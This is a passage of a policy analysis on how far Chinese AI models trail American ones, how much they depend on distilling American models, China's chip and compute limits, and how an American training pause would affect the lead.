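Kimi K3 seemed to change that in July 2026. After new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Kimi K3, which supported this impression. But by Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and by mid-September new American models had pushed it down to ninth place. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind at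 release.

Whether the gap is still closing depends on the measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and later at 3 percent. Raschka's lags at release also shortened between July and November. But Dborin's average over many benchmarks barely moved, and Epoch AI had earlier put the gap between open and closed models at three months, slightly less than its figure for 2026. China has clearly caught up a great deal since 2023. The evidence that it is about to draw level is much weaker, because it comes mainly from general indexes shortly after a big Chinese release.

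### A defensible range

For released models in December 2026, a lag of three to eight months is defensible, and about five is a reasonable single guess. The low end is Raschka's 93 days. Much shorter estimates either count only to the day of a Chinese release or rely on tests that developers know well. The high end is CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It may now be too high, since GLM-5.2 did better two months later and the Kimi models came after that, but CAISI has not published a full evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

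The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a wider range of 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The center's benchmark comparisons used Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which newer Chinese models have since overtaken, so a 12-month lag in overall ability is hard to defend today, though it is still possible in particular skills. Unreleased models probably extend the American lead, perhaps by a few months, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much.

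## How much does Chinese progress depend on copying American models?

Chinese companies train their models partly on answers from American ones, and Anthropic alone attributed more than 60 million exchanges with Claude to them in 2026. Nobody knows how much worse Chinese models would be without this. Copying probably makes catching up faster and cheaper, especially in coding and in work with software tools. But the best Chinese companies do enough original work that they could probably keep improving without it, though more slowly.

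A common reply to the China objection is that a follower who copies cannot pass a leader who has stopped. If Chinese models improve mainly because American models do, a pause at the American frontier would eventually hold back both countries. The premise that China can cross the self-improvement threshold alone would then be false.

### Homegrown and US-derived capability

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide what makes Chinese models good into two parts. Homegrown capability comes from China's own compute, researchers and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. For anyone considering a slowdown, they argue, the size of today's gap matters less than what the gap would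 become if the United States slowed down, and that depends on the mix. They don't put a number on it.

The oldest way for Chinese labs to learn from American ones is to read their published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. Competitors can also learn from a product without a paper explaining it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which does the same. Knowing that an approach works spares a follower the expense of trying others that fail. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

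A training environment is a simulated workplace in which a model learns by trial and error, such as a fake online shop with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the model completed them. A Chinese company that buys one from a supplier to American laboratories also gets some of the laboratories' knowledge about which skills are worth training. A pause on training in the United States would not by itself stop those suppliers from selling abroad.

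Staff who return to China from American labs know those labs' methods. That knowledge normally goes out of date within a year or so as the field advances, but it would stay useful for longer if American research paused.

Espionage could do far more, because a thief who took a model's weights would have the model itself, possibly before its owner had released it. Harjas (2026) notes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employee accounts. Harjas infers that a state's hackers could steal an automated AI researcher and erase the American lead at the worst possible moment, and concludes that American companies should not develop more advanced models until they are secure against such attacks. Breaking into employee accounts is some way short of stealing a frontier model, but theft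 is the one route by which racing ahead could itself help China cross the threshold.

Chinese engineers can also use American models as research assistants, to write training code or find out why an experiment failed. This help would continue during a pause unless American companies also withdrew their models. It doesn't obviously limit Chinese models to the level of the American ones, since people regularly use tools to build better tools.

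### How distillation works

Distillation is the form of copying with the most evidence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes it as passing abilities from a "teacher" model to a "student", usually a smaller one. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make cheap versions for customers. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

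A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. A company that owns the teacher can show the student all of those probabilities. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to word x and q(x) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two match exactly. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 95 percent and Sydney 3 percent, and the student learns both the answer and the likeliest mistake. An outsider normally sees only the finished text. From that example the student learns "Canberra" and nothing else, so it needs many more examples to recover what the probabilities would have shown.

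When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also tested how well smaller models could learn by copying a stronger one. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 of R1's answers and similar examples. One of them, roughly a twentieth of R1's size, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead solved 47 percent. Copying was cheaper and worked better at that size, but the copy still scored below R1. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits might still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

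Distillation works best for skills that show up in the text, such as reasoning through a problem or calling a software tool at the right moment, and works badly for whatever the examples leave out. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that human raters at first judged the copies about as good as ChatGPT. But on tasks that the examples barely covered, the copies had hardly improved. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Those models were small, and the method has improved a lot since. But in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also said that foreign copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

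A model trained on another model's answers also learns little about tasks the other model refuses to do. American companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, and Kimi K3 was furthest behind in hacking last summer. Copying would explain that pattern, though Moonshot may have cared less about hacking than about coding.

Developers can also use an American model to set training tasks and grade the answers. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and says other developers use such models to generate tens of thousands of tasks for trial-and-error training. The model being trained then finds its own answers. Since it is often easier to recognise a good solution than to produce one, a model trained this way can in principle surpass the American one.

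### What the American companies have disclosed

In a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it reported that the three labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

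SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges, including those in Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. Adding these brings the total above 64 million, even if they include the 3.4 million from February.

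OpenAI then published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. It wrote that, from the first week of July, the operators had tried to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal working, which customers don't normally see. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts.

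| Disclosed in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges |
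| September | OpenAI | Users linked to Moonshot | 16,000 extraction requests |

All these numbers come from the accusers, and SCSP labels its figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. In July, hours after Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, even OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Kimi K3 had learned from his company's models (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

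Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it. The quick switch suggests that MiniMax finds a newer model more useful to copy than an older one, as the reply about copying predicts.

### Does copying explain the catch-up?

Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of these Chinese companies depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its evidence is mostly the volume and focus of the requests. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used in its own experiment with R1, while MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times the number in that experiment. So the exchanges were probably a minor part of DeepSeek's training but could have been a major part of MiniMax's. We can't tell from these numbers how the resulting models would have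 scored without Claude.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions against the companies, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company. It infers from the scale and persistence of the campaigns that they must be valuable. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the companies depend on distillation, because a company would go to a lot of trouble to save two months of work it could have done itself.

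The timing of Chinese progress is hard to explain by copying alone. The American lead on Epoch AI's index shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP's chart, before Chinese progress stalled. Most of the catching up came before the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, though Chinese companies may well have copied earlier, when American companies were watching less closely. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains and that benchmark scores can't be used to separate those gains from copied ones.

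The heaviest copiers in the think tank's tally are Alibaba and MiniMax, but the leading Chinese model is Moonshot's. Z.ai isn't in the tally, yet it built GLM-5.2, which the US government's testers rated level with GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend heavily on copying, because a company that copies discreetly would rank low in the tally, and American companies have since accused Z.ai of copying too.

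Specialists disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on copying American models. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with the head of Epoch AI's insights team, gives the question its own chapter. One reason to doubt that copying explains much of the progress is that companies everywhere can do it, yet very few have come within six months of the frontier. To benefit much from training on another model's answers, a company needs a strong base model and engineers who can train at enormous scale. Copying could still explain why Chinese companies that have both are five months behind rather than ten.

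### What Chinese companies do for themselves

Chinese developers have had to be inventive because they are short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as one response to this shortage, and more efficient design is another.

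DeepSeek's second-generation model, released in 2024, stored what it had already read in a new way that took 93 percent less memory than in the company's previous model. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, during training. Moonshot developed one that kept training stable for a model with a trillion parameters. These inventions are good evidence of homegrown ability, because nobody could have got them by questioning an American model like Claude, whose answers reveal very little about how its makers trained it.

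In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports the company's claim that a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai improved its efficiency roughly threefold just as American companies were making their models harder to copy.

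In July, Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" (CyberScoop). A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* describes "quiet confidence" in China that the country will get its AI training done, even if it never fully catches up. This only describes a mood, and people who depended heavily on copying might feel the same way.

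The number of capable companies also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. But the Chinese companies' successes are not independent. Just Security cites an analysis of how capabilities that a few Chinese companies extract from American models spread to the rest through open-weight releases and published techniques. A company that has never used Claude may therefore have learned from another that sent it millions of questions. Original ideas spread the same way, so if one Chinese company found a way past the American frontier during a pause, others would probably follow quickly.

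### The crackdown and its effect so far

Washington has threatened more than it has done. A bill introduced in April, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who is extracting American models. It would also create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. On 23 April the White House issued a memo promising to share intelligence with American companies and to "explore" ways of holding copiers accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

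An interagency panel approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to a company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it had still not listed anyone over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A Chinese analysis published by Fudan University describes the whole campaign as a new round of technology controls carried out "in the name of distillation". Washington may have mixed motives, but they don't affect whether the copying happened.

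The American companies have acted more decisively. Zhou describes new safeguards at Anthropic that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The companies cooperate less consistently, because their lawyers worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law.

Reuters' reporting in late November, carried by The Business Times, gives the first signs of an effect. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter. Before the new American rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November, Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the safeguards and any other early problems had delayed the model by about a month or two. The rule could push the release into 2027, but that delay would come from a shortage of chips. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its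 work, and the company has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is much gloomier about these companies' prospects. It may prove right about the combined pressure, but so far the damage from the safeguards alone looks modest. Moonshot's lag at release even shrank between July and November, although Kimi K3.1 Pro may have learned from answers that Moonshot had collected before the safeguards improved. The switch to Google and Meta also shows that safeguards are only as effective as those on the least protected good model, because a company blocked from copying two models can copy a third.

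### What happens when there is nothing new to copy

If half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and American companies stop, Chinese progress would barely slow for the first few months, because the best American models would still be ahead and Chinese companies could keep learning from them. The gap would close quickly because the American models would no longer be improving. Once Chinese companies caught up, they would have nothing left to copy and would continue at about half their former speed.

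This makes the reply much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A four-month pause might end before Chinese companies had run out of things to copy, so the United States would lose four months of its lead while their dependence on American models barely slowed them. Most of a three-year pause would come after Chinese progress had slowed.

Where American companies stop also matters. If they halted just short of the self-improvement threshold and left their best models on the market, China could reach the same point by copying them, and would then need only a little progress of its own to cross the threshold. If they stopped well short of it, or kept their strongest models private and secure, China would have much further to go on its own. This reply therefore supports an early pause more than one at the last safe moment.

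Chinese companies could also overtake American models that had stopped improving. A company can learn coding from one American model and mathematics from another, and end up slightly better overall than either. It can use American models to set and mark exercises for its own model, then train that model to surpass them by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. It can also keep using American models to help with research. A company that only copied could not pass a leader that had stopped, but no leading Chinese company only copies. Chinese progress would probably still slow once American progress stopped.

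### How to measure the homegrown share

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with outputs from American models in the data and once without, and compare the results on private benchmarks. Chinese companies could do this but have little reason to publish what they found. American researchers could approximate the test by starting from a Chinese base model with public weights and repeating only the later stages of training. But the base model might already have learned from American outputs on the open internet, in which case the test would understate the effect of copying.

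An easier test is to compare when specific abilities appear in American and Chinese models. If copying matters a great deal, Chinese models should match a new American ability soon after customers can use it, and take much longer to match abilities that American companies keep to themselves. Researchers could also look for useful abilities that appear first in a Chinese model. There is no recent example of a Chinese model coming first on overall scores.

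The crackdown is a natural experiment, but the chip rule came a few weeks later, so their effects are hard to separate. Z.ai may be the most informative company to watch because its data centre of Chinese chips is already partly running, which makes it less dependent than Moonshot on renting chips abroad. If GLM-5.5 arrives early in 2027 and is still only five or six months behind American models, despite better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, the homegrown share of Chinese progress is probably large. If it is built on those Chinese chips and is ten months behind, that suggests copying played a larger part.

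## Could China reach self-improving AI with the chips it can get?

With the chips it can get, China probably couldn't reach self-improving AI during a one-year American pause, but it might well do so during a five-year one. Even if Chinese companies learned to do without American models, they would still need the compute to train better ones. Nobody knows how much compute self-improving AI requires, and much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about that number.

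### Why compute matters more near the threshold

An AI company uses chips to train its models and to run experiments, such as training twenty small models to find the best of twenty recipes. People think up the experiments now, but near the self-improvement threshold, AI agents take over that work, and running them uses chips that could otherwise go to training and experiments.

Suppose research speed is R = √(L × C), where L is the number of researchers and C is the compute for experiments. A country with as many researchers as its rival but an eighth of the compute works at about 35 percent of the rival's speed. Once the researchers are AI agents, their number depends on compute too, so L also falls to an eighth and the speed drops to 12.5 percent. The square root is only an assumption, but in any formula where speed rises with both L and C, a chip shortage slows research more when the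 researchers are AI agents.

Running the agents may take fairly little compute. Epoch AI cites a test in which an Nvidia server generated 1,920 tokens (pieces of words) per second per chip. Each user received 35 tokens per second, so each chip served about 55 users. If a research agent needed ten times as much compute as one of those users, 100,000 such chips could still run about 550,000 agents. Compute for experiments would then be scarce, so most of those agents could do little but write proposals.

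A country with few chips might also reach self-improving AI but then make slow progress. Reaching that point depends on how good its models are, while the pace afterwards depends heavily on how many chips the models have to work with.

### How much compute does each country have?

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's speed with that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. By this measure, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had been falling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*).

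Chinese developers can use more chips than Chinese companies own because they also rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total, including rented and smuggled chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That is roughly an eighth of the world's compute.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh as many as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's output therefore comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, a ratio of about 1 to 25. Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips in September, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*,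 still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it holds about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite pictures to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have been available. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Horinger has about as much as the world's largest site had in August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

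The 7 percent figure compares only two sites. Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that may match or slightly exceed it. Chinese companies also rent chips in Malaysia, which satellite pictures of China don't show. The size of a single site matters mainly because it is easiest to train a very large model in one place. China will stay far behind in site size for a while. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

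### Why Huawei can't simply make more chips

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and American export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Until then, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's.

Huawei could compensate with larger chips, but larger chips fail more often. If defects fall at random on the silicon, the yield, meaning the share of chips that work, is

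Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. A process that gives a 70 percent yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres gives only 12 percent for an AI chip of 800. This is probably why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, when its predecessor used two of about 665. At that defect rate, the change would double the share of working pieces from about 18 to 35 percent.

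Memory is currently the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain Chinese HBM, and half of that year's Ascend chips will use slower memory instead. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's 2028 output would have the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would reach 11 percent.

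Huawei also can't meet demand for its AI chips at home, so in September it shelved plans to sell them worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### Buying, smuggling and renting American chips

In January 2026 the US government allowed exports to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The rule in the Federal Register capped these shipments at half the volume that went to American customers. Three million H200s would have given China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But Beijing blocked Nvidia imports and pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and on 17 November Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China, according to Parekh.

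Chip smuggling shows up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* takes the gap as a sign that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips. The low end of its estimate for all smuggled compute is 290,000 H100-equivalents. After the US cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, renting chips became more popular than smuggling them.

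Estimates of how much compute China rents vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. ServerNews (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that puts the figure at one million this year and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If one million is right, Chinese companies rent more compute abroad than Huawei produces in a year. According to reporting by The Information that Parekh cites, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips by renting them abroad, and those chips were vital in training Kimi K3.

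The Commerce Department's new rule, in force since 19 November, targets this kind of remote access. Data centers abroad now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because Washington sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there will end up elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

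Existing data centers have until about mid-February to get a licence, so most of the effect is still to come. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. The forecast of 2.8 million predates the rule and is probably far too high now, unless Chinese companies rent through intermediaries on a large scale. Enforcement has been patchy. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is being investigated on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a clash with Beijing.

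### Can cheap electricity make up for weak chips?

Electricity is China's one clear advantage, as Tian and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Plentiful power lets Huawei connect thousands of weaker chips and worry less about the electricity they waste. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a million would need about 2.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. China can build that much generating capacity, but it would still need the chips.

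Electricity could matter more later. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, expected China to be well behind in 2027 but gave it "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then China might have its own advanced lithography machines, and American companies might be running short of electricity.

### Serving a model and training one

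According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That means the chips can serve a finished model to customers, but not that DeepSeek could have trained the model on them.

Serving a model is easier than training one. A small group of chips can hold a copy of the model and answer requests by itself, and if the group fails, another takes over. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips to work on one task and constantly exchange results, so slow connections or buggy software can hold all of them up. Serving also depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia in that than in calculation speed. The better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 reads memory half as fast as Nvidia's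 B300 but calculates only about a seventh as fast.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but failed, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia (Epoch AI). It did use Huawei's chips for some of the training of V4, released in April, but how much is not known (Quartz, 2026). The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips (discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). If that is true, large training runs on Chinese chips are already possible, though they probably cost more.

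DeepSeek's statement still matters for self-improvement. An AI that does research is a trained model that has to be run on chips, and training by trial and error consists largely of running a model to generate attempts. Ascend chips that take over this work free Nvidia chips for other work.

### Would the shortage keep China from crossing?

People who think the chip shortage would keep China from reaching self-improving AI can point to shortages of chipmaking machines, memory and working chips. China is also losing access to the chips it rents. Self-improvement would make the shortage a bigger disadvantage, because American companies would have many times more compute for agents and experiments. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia.

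The obvious objection to this view is that Chinese models are only about five months behind American ones, even though China has so little compute. The gap is this short partly because copying spares Chinese companies many experiments, and partly because human researchers still do much of the thinking and China has plenty of them. Both advantages would help less at the threshold of self-improving AI if American companies had paused.

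The other side expects better algorithms and a state project to make up for China's shortage of chips. Z.ai, for example, claims to have made its latest model about three times as efficient. Such gains help both countries in a race, but during a unilateral pause only the country still training can use them to build something more capable.

China could also gain a lot by pooling its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's AI compute serves other purposes, so no American company has close to the American total. If China lost all its rented chips, it might still have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2, the largest American site. The government could give all of that compute to one project if it were willing to take the chips from their owners.

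In practice it would get less than that, because the chips are of different makes, sit in many places, and mostly already have customers. The largest projects so far are modest. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported DeepSeek plan for 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia. They would equal about 80,000 H100s, making the project comparable in size to Horinger.

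### What a pause of one, three or five years would change

Most of the figures above compare China with the United States, but that comparison matters less during an American pause. Nvidia could make a hundred times as much compute as Huawei, but that wouldn't keep China from reaching self-improving AI if American companies weren't allowed to train on it. China's chances depend on whether it has enough compute in absolute terms, and the amount it needs falls as algorithms improve.

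The table assumes that a pause starts in January 2027 and that every year better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result. The halving is a guess, and Chinese researchers working alone might be slower. The production figures come from Epoch AI, and the last one is from an optimistic scenario.

| Length of pause | Compute needed at the end | Huawei's yearly output, in H100-equivalents | If chips are decisive | If algorithms and pooling can make up for chips |
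|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1/2 | Probably under 1 million | China falls short | China might cross if it was already close |
| Three years | 1/8 | About 1 million in 2028 | China probably falls short | China probably crosses |
| Five years | 1/32 | 12 to 18 million in 2030 | China could cross | China very likely crosses |

A one-year pause looks fairly safe on hardware grounds. Huawei's new chips might not replace the rented ones that China stands to lose, so China would have to rely almost entirely on the halving of the compute needed to reach the threshold. That would be enough only if the threshold now requires no more than about twice the compute that a Chinese project could gather today.

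After three years, the answer depends mostly on algorithms. If reaching self-improving AI takes eight times the compute China can pool now, the assumed algorithmic progress would cover the whole difference without any more chips. The chip gap would therefore keep China from getting there for three years only if the threshold needs far more compute than that, or if Chinese algorithms would improve much more slowly without American ones to learn from.

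The argument that a lack of chips would stop China becomes weak over five years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 alone would be four to six times all the compute China can use today. That may be too high. The Chinese government's own target for 2030, 9,800 exaFLOPS, equals only 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, depending on the precision used to count operations. But even 5 million would be nearly twice what China has now, and by then the same result might take a thirty-second of the compute it takes today.

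## How much of its lead would the United States lose in a pause?

If American companies paused for six months and China did not, the United States would probably lose between two and six months of its lead. After about a year, it would probably have no lead left. These estimates depend on how big the lead is and on how fast China would advance during the pause, and researchers know much less about China's speed than about the lead.

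### The simplest case

It helps to count progress in months of the leader's former pace. One month of progress is then whatever American companies achieved in a typical month before they stopped. Let L be the American lead in these units, P the length of the pause in months, and s China's speed as a fraction of the former American pace. During the pause the Americans add nothing and China adds s × P, so

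lead left = L − s × P,

and the lead is gone when P = L / s.

If the lead is six months and China keeps up the full American pace, a six-month pause uses up all of it. If China moves at half that pace, the same pause uses up three months of the lead, which would last a year. The measured lag of Chinese models is between three and eight months. If s, China's pace as a fraction of the full American pace, could be anything from 0.3 to 1, the lead would run out after between 3 and 27 months. That range is too wide to guide the choice of a pause's length, and a better estimate of s would narrow it at least as much as a better benchmark of the lag would.

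### When China can still copy

Chinese companies would also slow down during the pause once they had nothing new to copy. The numbers in the following example are an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose the United States pauses with a six-month lead. While China is behind, it copies American models and moves at its full former pace, so it draws level at month 6. It then continues alone at 0.4 of that pace and is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 months ahead by month 18. If American companies instead block all copying from the first day, China moves at 0.4 of its former pace throughout. It draws level at month 15 (6 / 0.4) and is 1.2 months ahead by month 18.

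| Months into the pause | American lead if China copies | American lead if China cannot copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 12 | −2.4 | 1.2 |
| 15 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 18 | −4.8 | −1.2 |

From month 6 on, the two columns differ by a constant 3.6 months. Blocking copying saves the United States only that much of its lead, however long the pause lasts, while each extra year of pause takes away another 4.8 months. Protection against copying therefore matters a great deal in a pause of six or twelve months, but in a pause of several years the loss depends almost entirely on China's own speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the ways China benefits from American work, partly because American companies can do something about it.

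In reality, China would slow gradually from full pace to 0.4, because copying probably helps less as the gap closes. If the extra speed from copying shrank in proportion to the gap, China would catch up after about nine months in this example.

For comparison, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. With a lead of six months, that implies an average s of 0.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, also concludes that slowing the United States slows China, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up.

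But a catch-up time of one year is consistent with quite different assumptions about China's own ability. China might move at a steady 0.5, with or without American models to learn from. Or it might start at full pace and slow down as copying helped less, in which case catching up in a year implies a speed of only about 0.2 without American models to copy. China would draw level at month 12 in both cases, but six months later it would be three months ahead in the first case and only about one month ahead in the second.

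### How fast could China go alone?

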